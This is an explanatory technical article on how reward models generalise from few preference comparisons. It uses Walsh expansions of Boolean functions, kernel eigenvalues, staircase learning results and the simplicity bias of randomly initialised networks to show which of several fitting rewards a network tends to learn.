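# What reward models learn from a small number of comparisons

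## Reward models and what a few comparisons leave undecided

A reward model is a neural network that gives each output of an AI system a single number, its score. Developers train the network on comparisons, which are pairs of outputs where somebody has marked the better one. Training pushes the marked output's score above the other's. Afterwards the network can score outputs that nobody has judged, and developers use those scores to train a second system, most often a language model.

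The comparisons cover a tiny part of what the reward model will later score. Many scoring rules rank every training pair the same way but rank other pairs differently, so the data alone do not determine which rule the network learns.

Reward modelling took shape as a research direction with *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which proposed splitting the training of an AI agent into two parts. A reward model learns from a user's feedback what to achieve, and a policy, the system that acts, learns by trial and error how to achieve it. This is attractive because people can often judge a result that they could neither produce themselves nor specify in a formula. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the approach works only if the reward model generalises correctly from the feedback it got.

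For language models, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025) describes the standard recipe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a pretrained model, which can only continue text, and fine-tune it on example answers until it follows instructions. They collect comparisons between answers and train a reward model on them. Then the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model.

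OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established this recipe, had about 33,000 prompts in its reward-model data. Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, so they provide much less information than the same number of independent pairs would. Post-training now has many more stages, and where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, developers often reward correctness directly. They still use learned reward models for qualities that no program can check, such as tone and helpfulness. They also use them as filters, sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

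A reward model is usually a converted language model. In the common design that Lambert describes, a small linear layer maps the network's internal representation at the last token of the answer to a single number. The rest of the network starts with the language model's weights, so a reward model has already learned a great deal when its training begins.

### From comparisons to scores

A comparison contains no scores, only a winner. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the missing link. It is an assumption about how scores give rise to choices: each item has a positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of an item is exp(r), where r is its score, then

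P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives the form that people use in practice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns a score gap of 0 into a probability of 0.5, a gap of 2 into about 0.88 and a gap of 4 into about 0.98.

Training then follows the ordinary statistical recipe of maximum likelihood: find the scores under which the recorded choices were most probable. For a single comparison this means making the logistic loss small,

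loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

The loss is log 2, about 0.69, at a gap of 0 and about 0.13 at a gap of 2. It never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gaps. But the gradient with respect to a gap shrinks as the gap grows, because its size equals the probability the model still assigns to the wrong choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

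The probabilities and the loss depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes neither. The added number can even vary from prompt to prompt, as Zhao proves, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt and the shift cancels. A raw score of 7 therefore has meaning only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

The Bradley–Terry model is a strong simplification. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its assumptions: preferences never run in a circle, one number captures everything the judge cares about, the probability of a preference depends only on the difference in scores, and the pairs are independent, with no effects of who judged them. Real data often violate these assumptions, but the problem described next would remain in full even if they all held and the judges never made a mistake.

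### Boolean inputs and the Walsh expansion

Nobody can list all the scoring rules that fit a set of comparisons between paragraphs of text, but if we replace the text with a few yes/no features, the whole list fits on a page. A Boolean input is a set of such features, each written as +1 for yes and −1 for no. With n features there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and a function of them can be written as a table with one entry for each.

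There is a second way to write the same table, and it makes the structure of a function much easier to see. Any function of Boolean inputs is a weighted sum of products of features. Majority of three bits is the standard example. It equals +1 when at least two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are +1, and −1 otherwise, and it has the formula

majority(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) / 2.

For example, at (+1, +1, +1) the features sum to 3 and their product is 1, so the bracket is 3 − 1 = 2 and the value is +1. At (+1, +1, −1) the sum is 1 and the product is −1, so the bracket is 1 − (−1) = 2 and the value is again +1.

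O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, derives the formula by building one small polynomial for each of the eight inputs. The polynomial for (−1, +1, −1), for instance, is

(1 − x₁)/2 · (1 + x₂)/2 · (1 − x₃)/2 · (−1).

At the input this polynomial was built for, all three fractions equal 1, so the polynomial equals −1, the correct value of majority there. At any other input, at least one fraction is 0, so the polynomial is 0. Adding the eight polynomials and simplifying gives the formula above. The same construction works for any table, whatever its size, and the result has no squares because the square of +1 or −1 is 1.

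Each table's weights are also unique, because the products form a basis. There are 2ⁿ products, one for each subset of the features (the empty subset gives the constant 1), the space of tables has 2ⁿ dimensions, and every table is a weighted sum of the products. Mathematicians call the products Walsh functions and the sum a Fourier–Walsh expansion, as in *On the Fourier spectrum of functions on Boolean cubes* (2017). O'Donnell calls the sum a "Fourier expansion". The name "Walsh expansion" avoids confusion with sines and cosines.

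Each weight is the average, over all inputs, of the function times the corresponding product, so it measures how well the two agree. Majority agrees with x₁ on six of the eight inputs and disagrees on two, so the weight on x₁ in the formula is (6 − 2)/8 = 1/2.

The degree of a term is the number of features multiplied together in it, and the degree of a function is the largest degree among its terms. A single feature such as x₁ has degree 1. Majority of three has degree 3 because it includes the term x₁x₂x₃, although its degree-1 terms account for three quarters of the total squared weight, which is 1. The degree of a term is also how many features one has to look at together to see its effect. For example, the product x₁x₂ has degree 2, and knowing only x₁ or only x₂ doesn't help predict its value. Current work on large networks uses the same expansion and notion of degree, for example *Noise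 Stability of Transformer Models* (2026).

### Four rewards that fit the same data

Suppose that an answer from a chatbot has three features that matter:

- x₁ is +1 if the answer complies with the request and −1 if it refuses.
- x₂ is +1 if the request is benign and −1 if it is harmful.
- x₃ is +1 if the answer is long and −1 if it is short.

Suppose also that in every training comparison the request is benign, the preferred answer is long and complies, and the rejected answer is a short refusal. In terms of features, (+1, +1, +1) beats (−1, +1, −1). Real data is less uniform, but refusals do tend to be short, and Lambert names length bias among the unexpected difficulties of RLHF.

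Four candidate reward functions, x₁, x₃, x₁x₂ and x₂x₃, each give the preferred answer a score of +1 and the rejected answer a score of −1. The gap is 2 for each function, so each has a Bradley–Terry probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. Multiplying all four by 10 would lower their losses by the same amount, so the training data provide no basis for choosing among them.

Yet they are very different instructions for a chatbot. Two test pairs are enough to tell all four apart. One compares a short compliant answer with a long refusal on a benign request, and the other compares a long compliant answer with a short refusal on a harmful request.

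| Reward | What it rewards | Higher score on the benign request | Higher score on the harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | complying | short compliance | long compliance |
| x₃ | length | long refusal | long compliance |
| x₁x₂ | complying if the request is benign, refusing if it is harmful | short compliance | short refusal |
| x₂x₃ | length if the request is benign, brevity if it is harmful | long refusal | short refusal |

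The developers presumably wanted x₁x₂. A language model trained on x₁ would learn to help with any request, including harmful ones, and one trained on x₃ would learn to pad its answers. The reward x₂x₃ shows how a small test can mislead. It correctly scores the refusal higher on the harmful request, but only because that refusal is short. If a long refusal were compared with a short compliant answer to the same request, x₂x₃ would score the compliant answer higher.

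The Walsh expansion makes the extent of the ambiguity exact. A general reward on three features has eight weights. For the training pair, the terms x₂, x₁x₃, x₁x₂x₃ and the constant take the same value on both answers and drop out of the difference. What remains is

gap = 2 × (weight of x₁ + weight of x₃ + weight of x₁x₂ + weight of x₂x₃).

Training only pushes this sum to be large. It doesn't determine how the network divides the sum among its four terms or what the network does with the other four. Majority of the three features also fits, with half of the sum on x₁ and half on x₃. A million more comparisons of the same kind would not help, since each would constrain the same sum. Comparisons of other kinds would help here, although *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that some ambiguity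 about a reward function can remain even with unlimited data.

Zhao gives a similar example from ordinary prose, in which a rater comparing two answers to a medical question prefers a cautious one that admits uncertainty to a shorter one that leaves out a critical caveat. The choice does not show how much the rater valued caution or concision, or how they would compare two longer answers, but the reward model still has to put numbers on all of this.

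Machine-learning researchers call a task underspecified when the data don't determine which of several co-occurring features matters. In *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), three models that answer questions about images gave identical answers on most training and validation data while relying on different parts of the picture. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found the same problem in 25 reward models, which had nearly the same accuracy on data like their training data but diverged on other data. When two reward models were trained on the same preference data but came from pretraining runs with different random seeds, they disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 candidate answers was best.

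### How much a handful of labels leaves open

The problem is larger than an example with three features and four candidates suggests. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs of n bits, and a function can assign +1 or −1 to each, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ such functions. That is 256 for three bits, 65,536 for four, and about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ for ten.

Each label fixes one entry in the table and so halves the number of functions that still fit. In the three-bit example, if the reward can only be +1 or −1, the training comparison fixes two entries, because the preferred answer must score +1 and the rejected one −1. This leaves 64 of the 256 functions. With ten bits, five labels rule out 31 of every 32 functions but leave 1,019 of the table's 1,024 entries blank. After a hundred labels, about 1.4 × 10²⁷⁸ functions still fit. If the reward can take any real value, infinitely many functions fit.

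For any input without a label, exactly half of the surviving functions give +1 and half give −1, because each way of filling in the rest of the table occurs once with each value. A learner that treated all surviving functions as equally good would therefore be guessing on every new input, no matter how many labelled inputs it had seen. Trained networks do much better than guessing on many tasks. They can do so only because they favour some functions over others before seeing the data, and the favoured functions often happen to be the right ones.

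Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner choose one rule over another when both fit the training data. Zhao illustrates this with addition on a five-hour clock, where 3 + 4 gives 2. A network that has seen three sums can fit them with zero training error using either a lookup table, which gives no sensible answer for a fourth sum, or the rule of addition, which gets the fourth right. But a bias towards compact rules doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In the chatbot example, x₁ and x₃ are the simplest available rules if simplicity is measured by degree, but the developers wanted a different rule.

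The sources of the bias are well known in outline. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the optimiser, the architecture, the order of the training data and the way the system splits text into tokens, among other things. The agenda treats it as an open question how each of these shapes the bias, and how the bias shapes behaviour on inputs unlike the training data.

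Suppose x₁, x₃, x₁x₂ and x₂x₃ all satisfy a set of comparisons. For reward models, the question is whether anyone who knows the network, its initial weights (random or pretrained) and the comparisons can predict, before training, which of the four the network will learn.

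## Why networks learn low-degree rules first

For a very wide network with Boolean inputs, one can calculate before training how fast the network will learn each candidate rule. The network learns each term of a rule's Walsh expansion at a speed that depends on the term's degree. It usually learns single features such as x₁ before products of many features.

Researchers call this tendency spectral bias, a name from *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018). Rahaman and colleagues trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the lower-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. When the researchers randomly changed the trained weights, the network's fit to the higher-frequency waves worsened most.

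Yes/no inputs have no waves, but degree takes the place of frequency. Flipping one feature reverses the sign of every product that contains it and leaves the other products alone. With d features, a random flip therefore reverses a degree-k term with probability k/d, so terms of low degree vary slowly from one input to the next. (From here on, d is the number of features and n the number of training examples.)

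### Two kernels

Suppose a network's output f(y) at a training input y is too high by an amount e. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on f(y):

change in weights = −η · e · ∇f(y),

where η is the learning rate and ∇f(y) lists the effect of every weight on the output at y. The same weights also produce the output at every other input x, which therefore changes too, by approximately

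change in f(x) = −η · e · ∇f(x)·∇f(y).

The last factor, ∇f(x)·∇f(y), is the neural tangent kernel, K(x, y). It measures how much a correction at y changes the output at x. In an ordinary network the kernel changes during training, because the gradients depend on the weights. Each weight changes less in a wider network, and in the limit of infinite width the kernel keeps its initial value throughout training.

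The conjugate kernel describes the network before training. Draw the initial weights at random many times and average the product f(x)f(y) over the draws. For a network with one hidden layer of units φ(w·x/√d), where φ is the activation function and w a unit's random input weights, this gives

K(x, y) = average over w of φ(w·x/√d) · φ(w·y/√d),

up to constants. The conjugate kernel also governs training if the hidden layers stay frozen and only the output layer learns, so the derivation below covers both kernels.

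In a fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights, the values of both kernels at two Boolean inputs x and y depend only on x·y, the number of features on which the inputs agree minus the number on which they disagree. The results that follow rely on this symmetry.

### One eigenvalue for each degree

Let the network train on all 2ᵈ inputs equally, with squared error as the loss. Its error at x then changes at the rate

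d error(x)/dt = −η · average over y of K(x, y) · error(y).

This averaging normally mixes the errors at different inputs. An eigenfunction of the kernel is a function that the averaging only multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (Yang and Salman, 2019) proves that, for Boolean inputs, every Walsh term is an eigenfunction whose eigenvalue depends only on the term's degree.

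The proof takes a few lines. Let χ(y) be the product of the features of y in some set S, and define zᵢ = xᵢyᵢ, which is +1 where x and y agree and −1 where they differ. Then yᵢ = xᵢzᵢ, so χ(y) = χ(x)χ(z), and x·y = z₁ + … + z_d. As y runs through all inputs, so does z. Hence

average over y of K(x, y)χ(y) = χ(x) · average over z of K(z₁ + … + z_d)χ(z).

The second factor is the eigenvalue. It doesn't contain x, and because the sum treats all features alike, it depends on how many features S has, not which ones. We write it as μₖ for a set of k features.

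The error on each term therefore shrinks independently of the others:

error on a degree-k term at time t = initial error · exp(−η · μₖ · t).

A term with half the eigenvalue takes twice as long to learn.

Yang and Salman also show that for any fixed k, the eigenvalue falls roughly as d⁻ᵏ when d is large. With 100 features and ignoring constants, the eigenvalue is about 1/100 for a single feature and one millionth for a product of three, so the product takes about 10,000 times as long to learn. The eigenvalues of all the terms add up to K(x, x), which stays bounded as d grows. Since there are about dᵏ/k! terms of degree k, all with the same eigenvalue, each eigenvalue can be at most on the order of d⁻ᵏ.

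It would be natural to conclude that a lower degree always means a larger eigenvalue, but the theorem is weaker than that. It states

μ₀ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₄ ≥ … and μ₁ ≥ μ₃ ≥ μ₅ ≥ …,

with no ordering between even and odd degrees. To see why, write the kernel as a sum of powers of x·y. The j-th power of z₁ + … + z_d multiplies out into products of j features, and repeated features cancel in pairs because their squares are 1. What remains has degree j, j − 2, j − 4 and so on. Even powers thus contribute only to even degrees, and odd powers only to odd degrees.

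A kernel may have no even powers. This happens with the S-shaped activation function erf if the units have no biases (constant offsets), because flipping the sign of every input then flips the sign of the output. Such a network can learn x₁x₂x₃ but cannot represent x₁x₂, the rule the developers wanted in the chatbot example. Yang and Salman call their theorem a weak simplicity bias, and their experiments show that the activation function, weight variance and depth can make this simplicity bias strong or almost remove it.

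### Three bits worked out

Take three features and one hidden layer whose units compute an exponential, φ(h) = exp(h), with h = w·x/√3 and each entry of w drawn from a standard normal distribution. Only the output layer learns, so the conjugate kernel applies. The average of exp(h) for a normal h with mean zero is exp(variance/2), and the variance of h(x) + h(y) is 2 + 2x·y/3. So

K(x, y) = exp(1 + x·y/3) = e · exp(x·y/3).

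The constant e only changes the unit of time, and we can drop it. The rest splits into one factor per feature, exp(z₁/3) · exp(z₂/3) · exp(z₃/3), so the average that defines the eigenvalue splits too. A feature that belongs to the term contributes the average of z·exp(z/3), which is sinh(1/3) ≈ 0.3395. A feature outside it contributes cosh(1/3) ≈ 1.0561. Therefore

μₖ = 0.3395ᵏ × 1.0561³⁻ᵏ.

| Degree | Terms | Eigenvalue | Time to remove 99% of the error (η = 1) |
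|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | constant | 1.178 | 3.9 |
| 1 | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0.379 | 12.2 |
| 2 | x₁x₂, x₁x₃, x₂x₃ | 0.122 | 37.8 |
| 3 | x₁x₂x₃ | 0.039 | 117.6 |

Each additional feature makes a term about 3.1 times slower, and the three-way product takes nearly ten times as long as a single feature.

Suppose the network learns majority, (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2, starting from an output of zero. At time 12, the coefficients of the single-feature terms have reached 99% of their target values, but the coefficient of the product has reached only 37%. The output is about 1.30 at (+1, +1, +1) and 0.68 at (+1, +1, −1), where the target is 1 for both. The sign is already right on all eight inputs because the single features alone determine the majority, so the rest of training only corrects the size of the outputs.

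If both layers learn, the neural tangent kernel applies, and the same calculation gives eigenvalues of 1.557, 0.852, 0.387 and 0.161. The product then takes only about five times as long to learn as a single feature. Yang and Salman likewise report that training all the layers usually favours high-degree terms more than training only the last layer does.

In the chatbot example, the small exponential network would learn to reward complying (x₁) or length (x₃) about three times as fast as it would learn the intended rule, x₁x₂. But these speeds assume that all eight inputs are equally common, which they aren't in real data. If 90% of requests are benign, x₁x₂ equals x₁ on 90% of inputs. A network that has learned x₁ has therefore already removed most of its error on x₁x₂, and its remaining error comes from the harmful requests.

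Walsh terms are generally no longer eigenfunctions when the data are uneven. *Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data* (2024) instead computes eigenvalues on a symmetric reference distribution, such as the uniform one on Boolean inputs, and uses them to bound what a network can learn from a correlated dataset. The bound applies to performance on the reference distribution, so a network might still do well on inputs like its training data, where a function that is easier to learn may give the same answers.

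### How many examples each degree needs

When the network sees only n examples, training longer isn't enough to learn every term. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) describes this limit as a budget for kernel regression, which is equivalent to training an infinitely wide network. The paper defines a Walsh term's learnability as the average product of the term and the function the method learns when that term is the target. Learnability is 0 if the method has learned nothing about the term and 1 if it has learned the term perfectly.

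They prove that if the method fits its training data exactly, the learnabilities of all 2ᵈ terms add up to n. Each example buys one unit, and a kernel that spends more on one term has less for the others. They also derive an estimate of how the budget divides,

learnability of a degree-k term = μₖ / (μₖ + κ),

where κ is the same for all terms and takes whatever value makes the total n. This estimate isn't rigorous, but it matched their experiments closely, including tests on Boolean inputs with ordinary networks of four hidden layers and 500 units per layer. In one set of tests the agreement held down to a width of 20.

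All terms of the same degree have the same eigenvalue, so they receive equal shares of the total learnability. The network therefore can't learn one term of degree k well without learning all of them well, which takes about dᵏ/k! examples when there are d features. With 100 features there are 100 single features, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. For the exponential kernel with 100 features and 1,000 examples, the formula gives a learnability of about 0.93 for a single feature, 0.12 for a pair and 0.001 for a triple. The pairs take more than 600 of the 1,000 units of learnability, but divided among 4,950 pairs, that lets the network recover only about an eighth of each pair's weight.

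Proofs for large d support the same conclusion. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, show that kernel regression approximately keeps the part of the target made of the top eigenfunctions and drops the rest, where the cut-off depends on n. On Boolean inputs, kernel regression with between dᵖ and dᵖ⁺¹ samples can learn a polynomial of degree at most p. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) starts from this result. The error on a target with terms of many degrees therefore falls in steps as the dataset grows, though it can peak at the edge of a step before it falls (*Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, 2023).

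Parity, the product of all d features, is the extreme case. Simon and colleagues combine their budget with the ordering theorem to bound its learnability. For odd d, parity has the smallest eigenvalue of the 2ᵈ⁻¹ odd-degree terms, so its learnability is at most n/2ᵈ⁻¹. With 21 features, reducing the mean squared error to a quarter of its starting value takes at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible inputs. This difficulty comes from the kernel's bias, not from parity itself. If the labels contain no errors, Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, can find the relevant features from a number of examples roughly proportional to d.

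Simon and colleagues suggest using their theory to build test problems in which a kernel method could learn either a desired function or an undesirable but simpler one. The four chatbot rewards are one such problem.

### Networks that learn features

A fixed kernel treats all triples of features alike, no matter how much evidence there is that only three of the hundred features matter. In an ordinary network, training can increase the first layer's weights on the relevant features, which changes the kernel and makes terms built from those features easier to learn. The infinite-width calculation leaves out this process, called feature learning.

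Its effect is clearest on targets that depend on only a few of many features. Compare

x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

Both functions have degree 3, and any method that fits a weighted sum of fixed features, such as a fixed kernel, needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either one. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) prove in *The merged-staircase property* that a wide two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent can learn the second function from on the order of d examples, which is not enough for the first.

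The lower-degree terms let the network learn the features one at a time. At the start of training, x₁ gives a clear signal on its own, so the first layer's weights on feature 1 grow. Once the network responds strongly to feature 1, the term x₁x₂ gives a clear signal about feature 2, and then x₁x₂x₃ gives one about feature 3. When the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, the network has to find all three features at once, because no single feature or pair of features gives any information about the product.

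Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, model this mechanism with a few simple equations. They give each feature i a strength aᵢ, which represents the first layer, and each term a coefficient b, which represents the output layer. The learned amount of x₁ is proportional to b₁a₁, and that of x₁x₂ to b₁₂a₁a₂. Learning x₁ raises a₁, which also appears in the expression for x₁x₂, so the network then learns x₁x₂ faster. The equations predict loss curves with flat stretches and sudden drops, and real two-layer networks roughly followed these curves, with drops at about the predicted times. The equations predict the loss less well on targets where individual units become highly specialised. They also do not follow rigorously from the network's own equations, and the inputs were Gaussian rather than Boolean.

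A network can make progress during such a flat stretch. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes earlier work on parities in which gradient descent gradually strengthened the relevant features during a long plateau in measured performance. The loss curve alone would therefore be a poor predictor of whether a network is about to learn a high-degree rule.

The staircase idea comes from *The staircase property* (2021), which proved that a sparsely connected network can learn hierarchical Boolean functions in polynomial time. The 2022 paper generalized the condition. A function has the merged-staircase property if its Walsh terms can be ordered so that each term adds at most one new feature. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ qualifies, because the four single features can come first and the product then adds nothing new. But x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ fails, because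 x₃x₄ adds two new features at once. In this setting, the property is necessary for learning from order d examples, and it is also sufficient except for certain functions whose coefficients balance in a special way.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure how badly a function fails the condition by its leap. The leap is the largest number of new features that any term adds when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ has leap 4, since its terms add one, two and four new features. They conjecture that a network that sees a fresh example at each step needs about d^(leap − 1) steps to learn the function, and never fewer than about d.

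| Target | Degree | Leap | Examples with a fixed kernel | Examples with feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | d | d |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 3 | d³ | d² |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 1 | d³ | d |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 4 | d⁴ | d³ |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 2 | d⁴ | d |

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Its last two rows show how much a stepping stone helps. With 100 features, adding the term x₁x₂ cuts the predicted number of examples needed from on the order of a million to on the order of a hundred.

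The conjecture covers both Boolean and Gaussian inputs, but the 2023 proof covers only a class of functions on Gaussian inputs, with two-layer networks and a modified form of training. For Boolean inputs there is an experiment in which a network of 300 units was trained on 100 features, with a target of four nested products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 features. The network learned the products in that order, with a long plateau before each new one. The first took roughly d steps, the next two about d³ each and the last about d⁴, as the conjecture predicts for leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5.

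Feature learning thus changes how hard high-degree rules are to learn, but networks still generally learn low-degree terms first. Higher-degree terms are easy to learn only if they build on the low-degree ones. A product with no lower-degree terms to build on is still hard for a network to learn, though less hard than for a kernel.

The structure of the inputs can also reduce the number of examples a network needs. In *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026), the label was the product of three hidden bits, and the network saw many features that fell into clusters. Once there were enough features, adding more hardly changed the number of examples needed. Text may be closer to this case than to independent bits, since a property such as refusing a request shows up in many words at once.

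Most of these proofs concern fully connected networks, whereas reward models are usually Transformers. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* reports experiments consistent with a bias towards low degree in both architectures. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared the two on parities of about half the input bits, so the networks had to discover which half mattered. The Transformers had the stronger simplicity bias. They coped better with wrong labels than the fully connected networks did, but they struggled to learn complicated parities even when these predicted the label perfectly and data were plentiful. The fully connected networks improved steadily with more data.

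With a fixed number of training steps, a larger set of distinct examples sometimes slowed the Transformers' learning so much that their final accuracy fell. The effect shrank but didn't disappear when Paren increased the number of steps along with the data. The comparison isn't a clean test of architecture, because the Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different learning rates and regularisation.

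### Small networks as logical formulas

Simplicity can also be measured by the length of a logical formula instead of by degree. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to study a network small enough that its feature learning can be followed in detail. The network's first-layer weights can only be −1, 0 or +1, and its biases are set so that each hidden unit computes an AND of some features or their negations. The output unit computes an OR of the hidden units. The weights therefore represent a formula such as "(A and not B) or (C and D)", with one non-zero first-layer weight for each feature or negated feature in it.

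The complexity of a function here is the number of entries in its shortest formula. A single feature has complexity 1, and a product of two features, which shows whether they are equal or different, has complexity 4. In general, a product of k features needs k × 2ᵏ⁻¹ entries, which gives 32 for four features and 448 for seven.

Even before training, networks with random weights tend to compute functions with short formulas. Mingard's thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), reports a study that drew random weights 100 million times for networks with four input bits. Constant functions were the most common result, and functions with long formulas were rare. Products of features were rarer than other functions with formulas of the same length.

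The same preference affected what the networks learned. The researchers trained them on 16 to 96 of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs. Gradient descent doesn't work directly on such discrete weights, so they used a random search that samples networks in proportion to how well they fit. The search eventually learned products of up to four features. It never did better than chance on products of six or seven, and for seven, more training data made predictions on the remaining inputs worse.

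They then added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In this network it is nearly the same as a penalty on long formulas, because it multiplies the probability of a function by about exp(−λ × complexity), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, the search found the shortest formula, eight clauses long, for a product of four features. The penalty did not help with longer products.

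Formula length and degree rank products of features in the same order of difficulty, but they place majority differently. The shortest formula for a majority of seven features lists all 35 ways of choosing four of them, which makes 140 entries, over four times as many as for a product of four features. By degree, majority is easier than that product, because single features account for 68% of majority's squared Walsh weight. Majority would also be easier for an ordinary network, because a single unit can compute it by adding up the seven features and checking the sign. The discrete network's hidden units can't add up features this way, so majority is complicated for that network.

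## How activation functions and initial weights change the bias

Developers choose a network's activation function, depth and typical initial weight size before training, and each choice affects which functions the network tends to learn. Researchers can measure this effect without training the network by drawing its weights at random many times and recording which function it computes each time. If a function comes up often, a large share of the possible weight settings produce it, so training is more likely to reach it than a function that only a few finely tuned settings produce.

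### Counting the functions of random networks

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) reports this experiment on networks with seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and a yes/no output. The units were ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions of seven yes/no inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the network can express almost all of them. If they were all equally likely, even the largest sample, ten billion draws, would almost certainly contain no repeats.

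Some functions appeared over and over. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(88.7 × r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. By this formula, the thousandth most common function appears about once in 90,000 draws. It made very little difference whether the weights came from a normal or a uniform distribution.

The common functions were also simple. The researchers wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string and measured how well a Lempel–Ziv algorithm, the kind behind zip files, could compress it. If K is the resulting complexity of a function f, its probability stayed below a bound of the form

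P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on f. This is only an upper limit, so a function can be simple and still be rare. Parity, for example, has a one-line description but is very hard for a network to learn. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained their network on part of the inputs, its error on the rest rose with the complexity of the target.

In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved where part of this bias comes from. They studied a perceptron with no bias term, a single unit that outputs 1 if w·x > 0 and 0 otherwise. Its input x has n features, each either 0 or 1. Let t be the number of inputs for which it outputs 1. If flipping the sign of any weight leaves the distribution of weights unchanged, then t is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

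The case of two features shows why. Suppose the first weight has size a and the second has size b, with a > b > 0. There are four equally likely ways to choose the signs:

- If both weights are positive, the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give 1, so t = 3.
- If only the first is positive, (1, 0) and (1, 1) give 1, so t = 2.
- If only the second is positive, (0, 1) gives 1, so t = 1.
- If neither is positive, t = 0.

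Each value of t occurs exactly once. The general proof shows that this holds for any number of features, because the 2ⁿ sign patterns give 2ⁿ different values of t once the sizes are fixed.

A uniform distribution over t favours individual functions that are constant or nearly so, because very few functions have an extreme value of t. With three features, this perceptron can compute 32 functions. There is one function each for t = 0 and t = 7, three each for t = 1 and t = 6, and six each for t = 2, 3, 4 and 5. Since every value of t has probability 1/8, the function that always outputs 0 has probability 1/8, while a function with t between 2 and 5 has probability 1/48 on average.

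Networks are also biased toward some functions over others with the same t. With seven features and t = 64, the most common were the seven that each copy one feature.

The theorem doesn't hold for features written as +1 and −1, because w·(−x) = −w·x. Exactly one of each pair of opposite inputs therefore gives 1, so t is always half the number of inputs. Adding a bias term with a large enough spread, or a few ReLU layers, brings back the preference for nearly constant functions. Mingard and colleagues proved that in infinitely wide networks without bias terms, adding a ReLU layer never weakens this preference and almost always strengthens it, whatever the inputs.

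### Why erf networks behave differently

How strongly a random network favours simple functions depends on its activation function and the variance of its initial weights. Yang and Salman repeated the seven-bit experiment with 10,000 random networks for each of several settings. With ReLU units, more than 10% of the networks computed the same function. Repeats became rarer when they replaced the ReLUs with erf units, whose S-shaped response levels off at −1 and +1, and increased the weight variance. At a weight variance of 4, all 10,000 networks computed different functions.

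The conjugate kernel explains the difference. When a very wide network has random weights, its output is a sum of Walsh terms with independent normal coefficients, and the coefficient on each degree-k term has variance μₖ, an eigenvalue of the kernel. For the ReLU networks, the constant term accounted for more than 80% of the total variance. A typical random ReLU network therefore computes a constant plus small variations, and reducing its output to yes or no usually removes them.

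For the erf networks without bias terms, all the even-degree eigenvalues were zero, including the one for the constant. Most of the variance was in the single features, but it was split among seven of them, and different mixtures of them give many different functions. Larger weights moved more of the variance to higher odd degrees. In an erf network with 32 layers and a weight variance of 4, all the odd-degree eigenvalues were equal. Such a network is equally likely to compute any of the 2⁶⁴ Boolean functions that change sign when all the inputs do, so it has no simplicity bias apart from that symmetry.

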